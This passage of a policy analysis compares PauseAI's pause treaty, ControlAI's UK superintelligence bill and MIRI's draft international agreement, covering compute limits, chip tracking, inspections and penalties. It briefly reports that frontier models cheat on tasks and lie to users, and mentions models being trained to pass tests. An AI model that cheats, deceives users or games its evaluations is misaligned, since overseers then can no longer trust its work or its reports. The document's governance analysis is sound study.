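PauseAI does not call for these models to be switched off. Its *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI and most future models would remain legal. The group does not regard current models as an existential threat. An earlier version of the FAQ called for a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4", while the later one refers to "more powerful general AI systems". A reader could take the later wording to mean systems more powerful than any available today, which would freeze the frontier at its current level. The limits in the February 2025 proposal are much stricter and would return new training to roughly the level of 2023.

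Today's leading companies might welcome a ban that covers only new training, because they could keep selling models they finished just before the treaty, while newcomers could not train models even half as good.

Post-training is a harder problem. PauseAI does not specify whether further post-training of an existing model counts as a new training run. If it does not, companies could keep improving their existing models. If it does, they would need an exception from the agency to retrain a model, even to correct a dangerous fault.

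The rule on deployment could reach further than the rule on training. PauseAI would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code. Every leading assistant writes code, so an agency that applied this test to products already on sale would have to withdraw the ones most people use. "Almost all" existing AI would still be legal, but only because most models are small and narrow. PauseAI seems from its FAQ not to intend this, but the treaty would have to exempt existing products explicitly. No agency could recall the copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

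### Could a pause backfire?

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that does what its supporters want. Even if they did, Belrose expects it would be harmful overall, because the institutions enforcing it would increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

PauseAI's page on the risks quotes Belrose on a different problem, hardware overhang. Chips would keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Once the pause ended, developers could immediately train far larger models, and abilities might jump before anyone had studied the steps in between.

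PauseAI replies that it would pause hardware improvements too, and that nobody should lift the pause until they know how to build safe AI, however good chips have become. The second point assumes that governments choose when the pause ends. If the treaty collapsed because of a war or a change of government, the better chips would be available immediately and the safety problem might still be unsolved.

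PauseAI argues that secret projects can be prevented because frontier clusters are hard to hide and the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan can keep chips away from uncooperative states. It thinks private groups would need at least ten years longer than the big companies to gather the resources for AGI in secret. A cluster of 800 chips is much easier to hide than a frontier cluster. But with today's methods, a hidden run of that size would produce a model well short of the current frontier, so the low limit leaves inspectors some room for error, though less as training methods improve.

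The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* illustrates how hard it is to contain a capability. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the concern. The essay concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop it. Since the suspension involved one government acting against one company, it is better evidence against partial halts than against a global one.

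PauseAI accepts that each country has an incentive to race. It proposes economic sanctions against countries that do not comply and, in extreme cases, military intervention. That might deter cheating, but a war over a data centre would itself be a catastrophe, particularly if the country that cheated had nuclear weapons.

PauseAI thinks China would have reason to sign if the treaty guaranteed that others would stop too. Its FAQ says China regulates AI more strictly than almost anyone, and was the only country to mention a possible pause at a UN Security Council meeting on AI safety. Da Rui and Fournes add that leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings of catastrophic risk, but they also cite a report that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion data centre plan. All this makes Chinese participation conceivable, but gives little indication of what China would want in return.

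A pause might also give less careful companies time to catch up with developers that at least began with safety in mind. PauseAI has a good but incomplete reply, which is that the pause has no fixed end date, so those companies would also have to show that they could build safely before anyone resumed training.

PauseAI has more trouble answering the objection that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. It would let the agency approve larger training runs if developers can assure their safety, but researchers would often want such a run because they didn't yet know how to do that. If progress stalled, PauseAI says, people could try to augment human intelligence with other technologies.

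PauseAI concedes that politicians will probably not adopt its proposal as written, and that a badly enforced international pause might be worse than none. It hopes to reduce this danger by being clear and consistent about what it wants, but that gives it little control over what legislators do. The page also contains no answer to Belrose's point about tyranny. PauseAI says there that it does not want to put all AI development in one organisation, but Belrose is worried about enforcement, and an agency able to track every advanced chip would have a great deal of power. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a tyranny, though it has never had the authority PauseAI would give this agency.

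### PauseAI Global and PauseAI US

PauseAI US is more independent than a typical chapter. PauseAI Global's charter (2026) describes a federation of local groups and chapters with a common mission and message. Da Rui and Fournes say the centre can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the name, but they call PauseAI US a distinct entity. It is a 501(c)(3), an American charity that can do only limited lobbying, and it has three employees, according to its development director, Alvaro Cuba.

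PauseAI US wants much the same thing as PauseAI, and describes its protests as calls for a pause in line with the PauseAI proposal. But it also campaigns for federal and state safeguards on frontier development, which American legislators could pass without waiting for a treaty, and lists legal strategies to slow AI among its work.

The two groups differ more in manner. PauseAI Global tries to look mainstream and keeps its distance from general anti-AI feeling, while Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, publicly tells people at AI companies that their work is morally wrong. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, Cuba defended this as a counterweight to the praise such people usually get, but other commenters called some of Elmore's posts unfair personal attacks.

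Elmore is also more relaxed about the form of an agreement, writing that both the treaty and the pause could take many forms, and that even a deal between the United States and China alone would be an improvement and a base for a wider one. Elmore leaves open whether AI must stay below some limit forever and what principle should determine that limit. PauseAI based its own limit on the best model available when the movement began.

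## ControlAI's UK bill against superintelligence

ControlAI asks British politicians to support two documents. Its three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* calls on the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law from May 2026, would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and no end date for the ban.

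### What signing the statement commits a politician to

The promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later presented the bill, quoted the promise to regulate "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". He complained that more than a year had passed without a government bill. Ministers could keep that promise through licensing or compulsory safety tests, without banning anything.

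The rest of the statement cites Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs who have warned of extinction. It describes specialised AI as helpful to science and medicine, and superintelligent systems as a danger to national and global security. Signing commits a politician to the view that superintelligence would be a threat and that the UK should regulate the most powerful AI, but not to a ban, prison sentences or any particular definition of superintelligence.

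The campaign's supporters can have quite different aims. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, counts more than 125 lawmakers behind the campaign and interviews one of its leaders, the peer Luciana Berger. Berger said success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". Someone could share all these aims and still worry that a new criminal law would deter investors.

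The MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September went further by asking him to support the bill. Stan names John McDonnell and Arlene Foster among them, both of whom had also signed the statement. ControlAI's website also makes the two requests separately, with an invitation below the statement for MPs to champion "a surgical bill to regulate frontier AI systems".

### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

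Section 3 of the bill defines a superintelligent system as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent or subvert the authorities. The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition doesn't require a system to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that was bad at writing poetry would still qualify if it could disable the country's defences. The definition also depends on ability rather than intention, so a superintelligence that obeyed its makers perfectly would be as illegal as one that did not.

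This definition avoids having to compare a machine with people on every kind of task. But nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the army, so a court would have to rely on expert opinion about something that had not happened. The lower boundary is unclear too. Criminals already use software to circumvent the police, so the bill relies mainly on the words "serious damage" to exclude ordinary systems. On 30 November, Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A prosecutor might well argue that a system able to mount such an attack by itself, on a more sensitive target, was already superintelligent under the bill.

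ControlAI has not settled on one definition. According to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the emergency shutdown amendment ControlAI worked on with Sobel in March referred to systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system had to meet all three conditions. The bill requires neither autonomy nor any effect on other countries, so it probably covers more systems.

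### Precursors

Much of the bill deals with precursors to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list these in regulations, starting with some that ControlAI's draft specifies.

Section 4 would require the home secretary to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed to speed up AI work, as a resource. The bill uses this listing to monitor suppliers. Under section 12, the home secretary would designate the main suppliers, such as large data centre operators, and these would have to record who uses their chips, how much and, as far as they know, for what. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of an offence, much as banks report suspicious payments. Unlike PauseAI's proposal or Aguirre's plan, the bill sets no limit on the computation that may go into a model.

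Section 5 covers four skills that an AI system might have:

- Cybersecurity attack: breaking into computer systems without authorisation.
- Human manipulation: getting people to do things that seriously harm themselves, other people or the public.
- Financial resource acquisition: getting hold of enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff.
- High-risk technology development: designing, making or buying dangerous technology, including weapons but also vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

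A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently", without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. Someone who supplies money or opens an account on the system's instructions does not count as directing it.

Section 6 covers research aims, which the bill calls accelerants. It names only one, automated AI research and development, meaning AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of designing, training or testing other AI systems, or designing chips for them.

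### The offences

Under section 7, a person commits the main offence by intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or facilitate its development, or by acting with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. Any activity designed to materially improve a listed skill counts as designed to facilitate superintelligence. A person charged with intentional development cannot argue in defence that they meant to produce benefits or that they followed the industry's own safety code.

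Under section 8, a person is reckless if there was a substantial risk that the work could lead towards superintelligence and they ignored it, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court presumes a substantial risk if the work led to a material improvement in a listed skill. It may consider the developer's own precautions, but not those meant to manage a superintelligence once it exists, such as a containment system.

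Section 9 makes it an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system. Section 14 bans automated AI research, and prosecutors would not have to show that the research had come close to superintelligence. But the ban applies only to research in which AI systems act with "material autonomy", meaning that they decide or materially influence the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved these before each important stage.

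This gives ControlAI an answer to the question FLI left open of whether AI-written code counts as self-improvement. A company could let AI write nearly all its code as long as people approved the direction at each stage. But approval can become a formality. Section 5 discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the skills, while section 6 has no such wording. A researcher who approved a hundred AI-written research plans in an afternoon, without reading any of them properly, might keep the company within the law.

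The ban would affect work already under way. The government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, wrote to Burnham on 29 November that companies are using AI to build their next models. It said there is evidence that this is speeding up development, but that how far the process will go is highly uncertain. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passage.

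Section 13 would require the home secretary to prescribe precautions for ordinary developers to avoid material improvements in the listed skills. The precautions must include filtering the training data and making sure that post-training does not reward dangerous behaviour. Developers would also have to manage abilities that carry over into a listed skill, as programming does into hacking. The home secretary would have to publish the reasoning for these rules before making them, including why they go no further than the danger requires, and then review that reasoning at least every six months.

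### Penalties for a company with £50 billion in turnover

A company convicted of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or of automated AI research, could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever is greater. The UK's Online Safety Act uses the same two figures. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion:

10% × £50 billion = £5 billion

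This is far above £18 million, so the maximum fine would be £5 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

£50 billion ÷ 365 ≈ £137 million a day

5% × £137 million ≈ £6.85 million a day

The daily fines could add another £2.5 billion over a year. The £18 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below £180 million. A start-up with no sales could be fined the full £18 million, which would presumably bankrupt it.

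The court would also have to order the company to forfeit the model, its training data, the code and the chips, and then have them destroyed unless investigators needed them as evidence. This could cost a company more than the fine if its most valuable possession is a trained model.

| Offence | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly | Life imprisonment | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
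| Deploying or operating it | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Automated AI research | Life imprisonment | The same |
| Ignoring the prescribed precautions | A fine set by regulations | A fine set by regulations |
| Concealing information, obstructing an inspector or disobeying a notice | Two years' imprisonment, a fine or both | A fine |

Section 22 would also make employees liable, by treating anyone who took part in a company's offence as having committed it themselves. To escape conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer may find the last of these hard to prove. But courts would consider seniority in sentencing, and the home secretary would have to set up schemes to protect whistle-blowers and people who report their own accidents.

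The draft still needs some correction, which a committee of MPs could easily make. Its penalty for ignoring the precautions refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing the home secretary's reasoning, but the offence is in section 13(9).

### Inspections and shutdowns

Sections 25 to 29 would give the home secretary several ways to intervene before a trial. Inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant, copy records and test AI systems. They could also forbid a company from watching or recording the tests, presumably so that it could not train its next model to pass them.

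The home secretary could issue a suspension notice to stop an activity that probably broke the law and created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. The bill sets no maximum length for these notices. A preservation notice would stop a company from deleting evidence.

An emergency direction goes further because it can apply to a company that has broken no law. The home secretary would need to believe that one of the listed skills had reached, or was approaching, a level that endangered national security. An attack in Britain like the July one on Hugging Face might qualify. The direction could shut the system down for up to six months. The home secretary could renew it, but would have to explain why to Parliament each time.

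The bill gives companies no special right of appeal against any of these orders. They would have to seek judicial review, in which a court mostly examines whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably, and has limited room to reconsider a technical assessment of risk.

### The bill in Parliament

Sobel presented the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a Ten Minute Rule motion, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Sobel told MPs that a superintelligence would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

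ControlAI had published its text the day before. At this stage an MP needs only a title and a brief description of the bill, so the Commons let Sobel introduce it without considering the clauses. The parliamentary title, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, drops the word "Security", and a definition quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities". Neither change affects what the bill would do, and the firm's summary otherwise matches the draft, including the new offences, the monitoring of precursors and the duty to seek an international agreement.

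On the same day, the government refused to support the bill, though ministers were exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Private members' bills without government backing usually have little chance of becoming law, and MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, 2026, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*).

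The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November but seems not to have happened. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which it could not have been if MPs had debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Bills like Sobel's usually go undebated, because the Commons gives private members' bills only 13 Fridays in a normal session, and bills from MPs drawn in a ballot go first.

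In the 19 November debate, Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who has signed ControlAI's statement, called for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to lead international talks when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

Ministers have become more worried over the past year, though they still have not proposed a ban. In November 2025 a minister told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but also that the UK already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government cited a bill on regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October ministers wanted to lead the world on AI safety but were struggling to agree on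 how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that countries must draw a line in the sand. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants a G20 deal on AI in 2027. This is much closer to ControlAI's position than the answers of the previous winter. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the principle rules out building one. But a company could accept the principle and continue developing AI while promising to work out how to keep control.

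### Three objections

The bill would not reach most of the work that worries ControlAI. Berger says Britain relies completely on American and Chinese models, and under section 38 nobody commits an offence through activities carried out wholly abroad. The section does cover projects carried out partly in the UK, if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps happens there. A court could therefore apply the Act to managers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters who approved and directed a training run in an American data centre, but probably not if Google moved those managers to California. The ban on deployment probably would not stop an American company from serving British users from data centres in the US either.

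So the law might mostly move work out of Britain. That would do little for British security if, as ControlAI believes, a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Section 34 of the draft partly accounts for this by requiring the government to prepare plans, involving the armed forces and the intelligence services, for a superintelligence developed abroad.

A second complaint is that ministers would decide too much of what the law means. The home secretary would write the precautions, describe the precursors and set the fines for ignoring the rules. Most of these regulations would take effect unless either House of Parliament rejected them. Both Houses would have to approve the addition of a new skill or research aim, a sensible safeguard for an offence that carries a life sentence.

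Leaving details to regulations makes sense because fixed limits like PauseAI's go out of date quickly, and ministers can update a regulation much faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But the bill gives the home secretary no deadline for listing the precursors. The ban on automated AI research takes effect only once the home secretary lists that research, so a government that disliked the law could keep the ban from taking effect for years.

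The listed skills pose the most serious problem, because developers improve them in their ordinary work. Suppose a company trains a model to write better software. The model also becomes better at finding weaknesses in other people's software and breaking in. An expert judges this to be a material improvement, so the court presumes that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to do so. If the company had ignored the prescribed precautions, the court could treat it as reckless unless there was evidence to the contrary. If it had followed them, it could still be convicted, because the court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have gone ahead.

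A company that trains a model to break into systems so that its customers can fix the weaknesses is in a worse position, because it intends to improve a listed skill. The bill therefore counts its work as designed to facilitate superintelligence, and its good purpose is no defence. The bill also binds government bodies and has no exemption for the intelligence services, so it might stop them from training such models for national defence. An agent that earns money from freelance work could also count if it earned enough to buy services or staff.

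It is hard to call this bill surgical, because the draft sets no minimum level of skill, so the offence of facilitating superintelligence could apply to a system that was nowhere near it. ControlAI could reasonably reply that the four skills are the ones an AI system would need to take power, and that a law covering only the final step would come too late. Section 13 also requires the burden that precautions place on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, but the main offence has no equivalent requirement. A clear threshold below which nobody could commit the offence would make the bill easier to defend, though ControlAI would then have to decide how much hacking ability to allow an AI system.

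### The case for Britain going first

ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement, and sections 32 and 33 would require the government to pursue one. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join, though the law could not compel the United States or China to agree. The government would also have to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year and report to Parliament on its progress.

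Sobel argues in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that Britain should not wait for other countries, because an uncontrollable system would endanger even the country that built it. On this view, a government that bans such a system gives up nothing worth having, whatever other countries do. In an essay published by the defence think tank RUSI, the former defence secretary Des Browne (2026) similarly argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since they share an interest in avoiding AI beyond human control.

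The argument for going first works only on governments that accept that a superintelligence could not be controlled. If ministers in Washington or Beijing think their own companies might control one, they will see a huge military and economic advantage in building it, and they will see a British ban as a competitor dropping out. The campaigners and the companies are divided by the same disagreement about control.

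PauseAI worries that a country which pauses alone could hand the lead to somebody worse. This is less of a problem for Britain, which does not have the lead. One objection to the ban is that it would be less useful because most training happens abroad, but for the same reason it would also do less economic harm. It would mainly hurt DeepMind and British companies hoping to catch up, which is awkward for supporters such as Berger who want more investment in British AI.

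Supporters also think that Britain has influence beyond the size of its AI industry. It hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first government institute for testing AI. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker repeated Baroness Harding's comparison with the Warnock committee, which advised the British government on embryo research in the 1980s (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when scientists could not keep embryos alive that long, and its work helped set a global standard.

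The fourteen-day limit on embryo research is a good precedent for acting early, since people give up an ability more easily before anyone has it. But any laboratory can measure fourteen days, whereas applying the bill's definition of superintelligence requires judging what a system could do to the British army. Countries also had much less to gain by cheating on embryo research than they would by cheating on superintelligence.

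In another January debate, Lord Fairfax, who has signed ControlAI's statement, feared there might be only about five years left to act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). If he is right, waiting for the great powers to negotiate before passing any national law could use up most of that time.

Sobel admits that the bill may not lead to an international agreement on its own, but thinks it would force the government to face the danger. The government has so far declined to support the bill, and Burnham now intends to seek a G20 deal without it, which weakens the case that a ban is needed before talks can start. A domestic law would still give Britain practical experience to offer, because its inspectors would have learned how to track chips and test models under legal powers. Its negotiators could also ask other countries to accept rules that British companies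 already followed.

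## MIRI's draft international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence

ControlAI's bill would require Britain to seek a worldwide ban but would leave most of the terms to diplomats. MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a set of terms in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop general AI from becoming more capable. People could keep using existing models, but new ones would have to be much smaller. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 38 times as much computation as the draft would allow.

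### Why MIRI would stop so far below the frontier

The draft starts from the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone. Developers cannot directly set the goals of the systems they train. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of whatever it was doing.

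As evidence, Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that the companies have not solved. Users can still get frontier models to produce forbidden material, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. These failures are good evidence that developers have poor control over their models, but weaker evidence that AI would cause human extinction, because cheating on a programming test is very different from killing people.

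A government could support the agreement without accepting its whole premise. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely. A government that believed the 10% figure would have a strong reason to seek a halt, though it would still want to know how much of the risk a halt would remove.

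If a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, a halt has to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake before the edge is visible. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers only discover what a model can do after training it, when it may be too late.

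MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit on training computation should be below what was used for some existing models, even though MIRI does not consider those models dangerous enough to threaten humanity. Better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, and MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later. By then, a model trained at the limit would be considerably better than one trained with the same amount of computation in 2025. MIRI also thought that frontier models might be only a couple of years from doing AI research by themselves.

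MIRI accepts that a cap set too low "would leave a huge amount of value on the table". It also describes its own cap as a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence under it with the methods available when the agreement begins. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four set a cap on training, and MIRI's is the lowest, at a tenth of PauseAI's limit and a thousandth of Aguirre's.

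### Two governments, each with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. At first it would have two members, the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. They could admit others later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

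Scher and colleagues chose this structure because the two countries lead the world in AI and neither is likely to join an agreement where others could outvote it. The council's unanimity rule would stop either country from loosening the limits alone, but it would also let either one block a permanent tightening, even if better training methods had made the old limits unsafe.

The veto causes more trouble when China or the United States comes under suspicion. A member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site where it suspects cheating, but the council has to approve it by consensus. The draft makes no exception for the country that owns the site, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the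 council votes to stop it, and the suspected country has no vote.

Refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious, and both governments would also check compliance with their own spies and satellites. The technical body would have to give them everything it learned. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites. Whistleblowers could report cheating through confidential channels, and other members would offer them and their families asylum. Having the two governments do their own verification is probably realistic about how they would behave, but it makes the agreement depend heavily on how well each can spy on the other.

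Other countries would have no vote unless the council admitted them. They would join mainly to get chips, since the draft denies non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, needs its own arrangement because many countries do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

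### What developers could still train

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could test for that safely, so the draft adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build one. This avoids the problem a British court would face under ControlAI's bill, of judging what an untested system could do to the army. The limits are:

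| Type of training | Computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| A new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| A new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025, so the ban would affect start-ups and well-funded university groups as well as the largest companies. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much.

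A developer who wanted to train a model in the monitored range would hand over its code, all its training data and an estimate of the computation needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, so an American hospital might have to wait for a Chinese official to approve its diagnostic model. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could stop it if the model developed worrying abilities. The technical body could exempt fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, even from the upper limit, but either government could veto the exemption.

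The draft specifies how to treat post-training of existing models, which PauseAI leaves open. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so companies could adjust their current products but not greatly improve them. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the cap, many available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues do not try to ban the use of these models because they do not think anyone could enforce a ban.

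The wording leaves a gap, though, because the limits apply to each run and the definitions don't add successive runs together. A company might do ten rounds of post-training on the same model, each just below 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later rounds, but it would be simpler to count each model's total compute, as Aguirre does.

### Why sixteen chips?

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and put it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

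An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, which is roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, sixteen of them manage:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

The time they need to reach the two main limits is:

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which the chips run twice as fast.

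The cluster rule helps enforce the cap on total training compute by limiting how fast a hidden project could train. Without the rule, inspectors would have to look for forbidden training on every group of chips in the world. The rule lets them mostly ignore small clusters, because anyone who wanted to break the cap on sixteen chips would have to run them for years. If the rule instead exempted clusters of up to 1,000 chips, a hidden project could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

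The pairing works less well for post-training, because sixteen chips can reach the 10²³ FLOP limit in about six months, which is practical for a determined group with an open model.

A cheater could also spread the work over many small clusters. Sixty clusters of sixteen chips would cost about $30 million and could together reach the cap in a month if they worked as efficiently as one cluster. The draft forbids this by treating chips networked for the same job as a single cluster, but enforcing that rule would still require detecting violations. MIRI returned to the problem in April 2026 with a study of how to detect illegal distributed training.

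Finding the clusters may be the hardest part. Intelligence agencies can probably locate sites with 10,000 chips from their size and power supply. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 chips and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. MIRI admits that a cluster of sixteen chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable". In an appendix to the draft, it expects authorities to need until the second year to register clusters that small, although Article V gives them 120 days. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. MIRI's cluster limit is probably below that point.

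That is less damaging than it sounds, because a low cap leaves some room for failure, as PauseAI's does. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years to match the computation used to train Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. With 2025 methods, a small amount of cheating would probably not produce anything close to superintelligence.

### Watching the chips

New chips are easier to trace because few companies make them. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Older chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

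Inspectors at a data centre would then have to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an old one. One method would use slow cable connections between groups of chips. In large training runs, these groups work on different data and constantly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. Running a finished model takes much less communication between groups, so slow connections would make large-scale training very inefficient while leaving existing services working. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work the operator declared and compare the results. Scher describes research on these methods as early-stage, and the draft requires operators to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot verify.

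Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, even though other countries would have much less warning of a violation.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between rival powers, suggests that this warning time may be a serious problem. As computing power grows during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, so the others have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for only 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast for MIRI's agreement, but MIRI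 wants a halt that could last decades.

The draft partly addresses the growth that drives Gan's result. The council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, and members would have to restrict research into better ones. If both measures worked, computing power would grow slowly and the clock would slow down. But the limit on production is optional, and both governments would have to agree to it.

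### The ban on research

Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they could not find a way to avoid it. If training methods improved threefold each year, after two years sixteen chips could do in about 200 days what had earlier taken them five years. A MIRI analysis from December 2025 suggested that the rate might be as high as 60-fold a year for matching an ability that somebody else has already reached. At that rate, the five years would shrink to a month after a single year. A cap on computation therefore cannot remain effective for long unless research on training methods slows greatly.

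The draft restricts research that would make general AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train, improve AI chips, or develop methods for training across scattered computers. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

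It is not clear which research the agreement would ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) studies how governments could check compliance with a ban like MIRI's, but deliberately leaves open which research to ban. Graduate students working on more efficient ways to train medical models would have to ask the technical body whether their work was legal, and many would presumably choose another subject.

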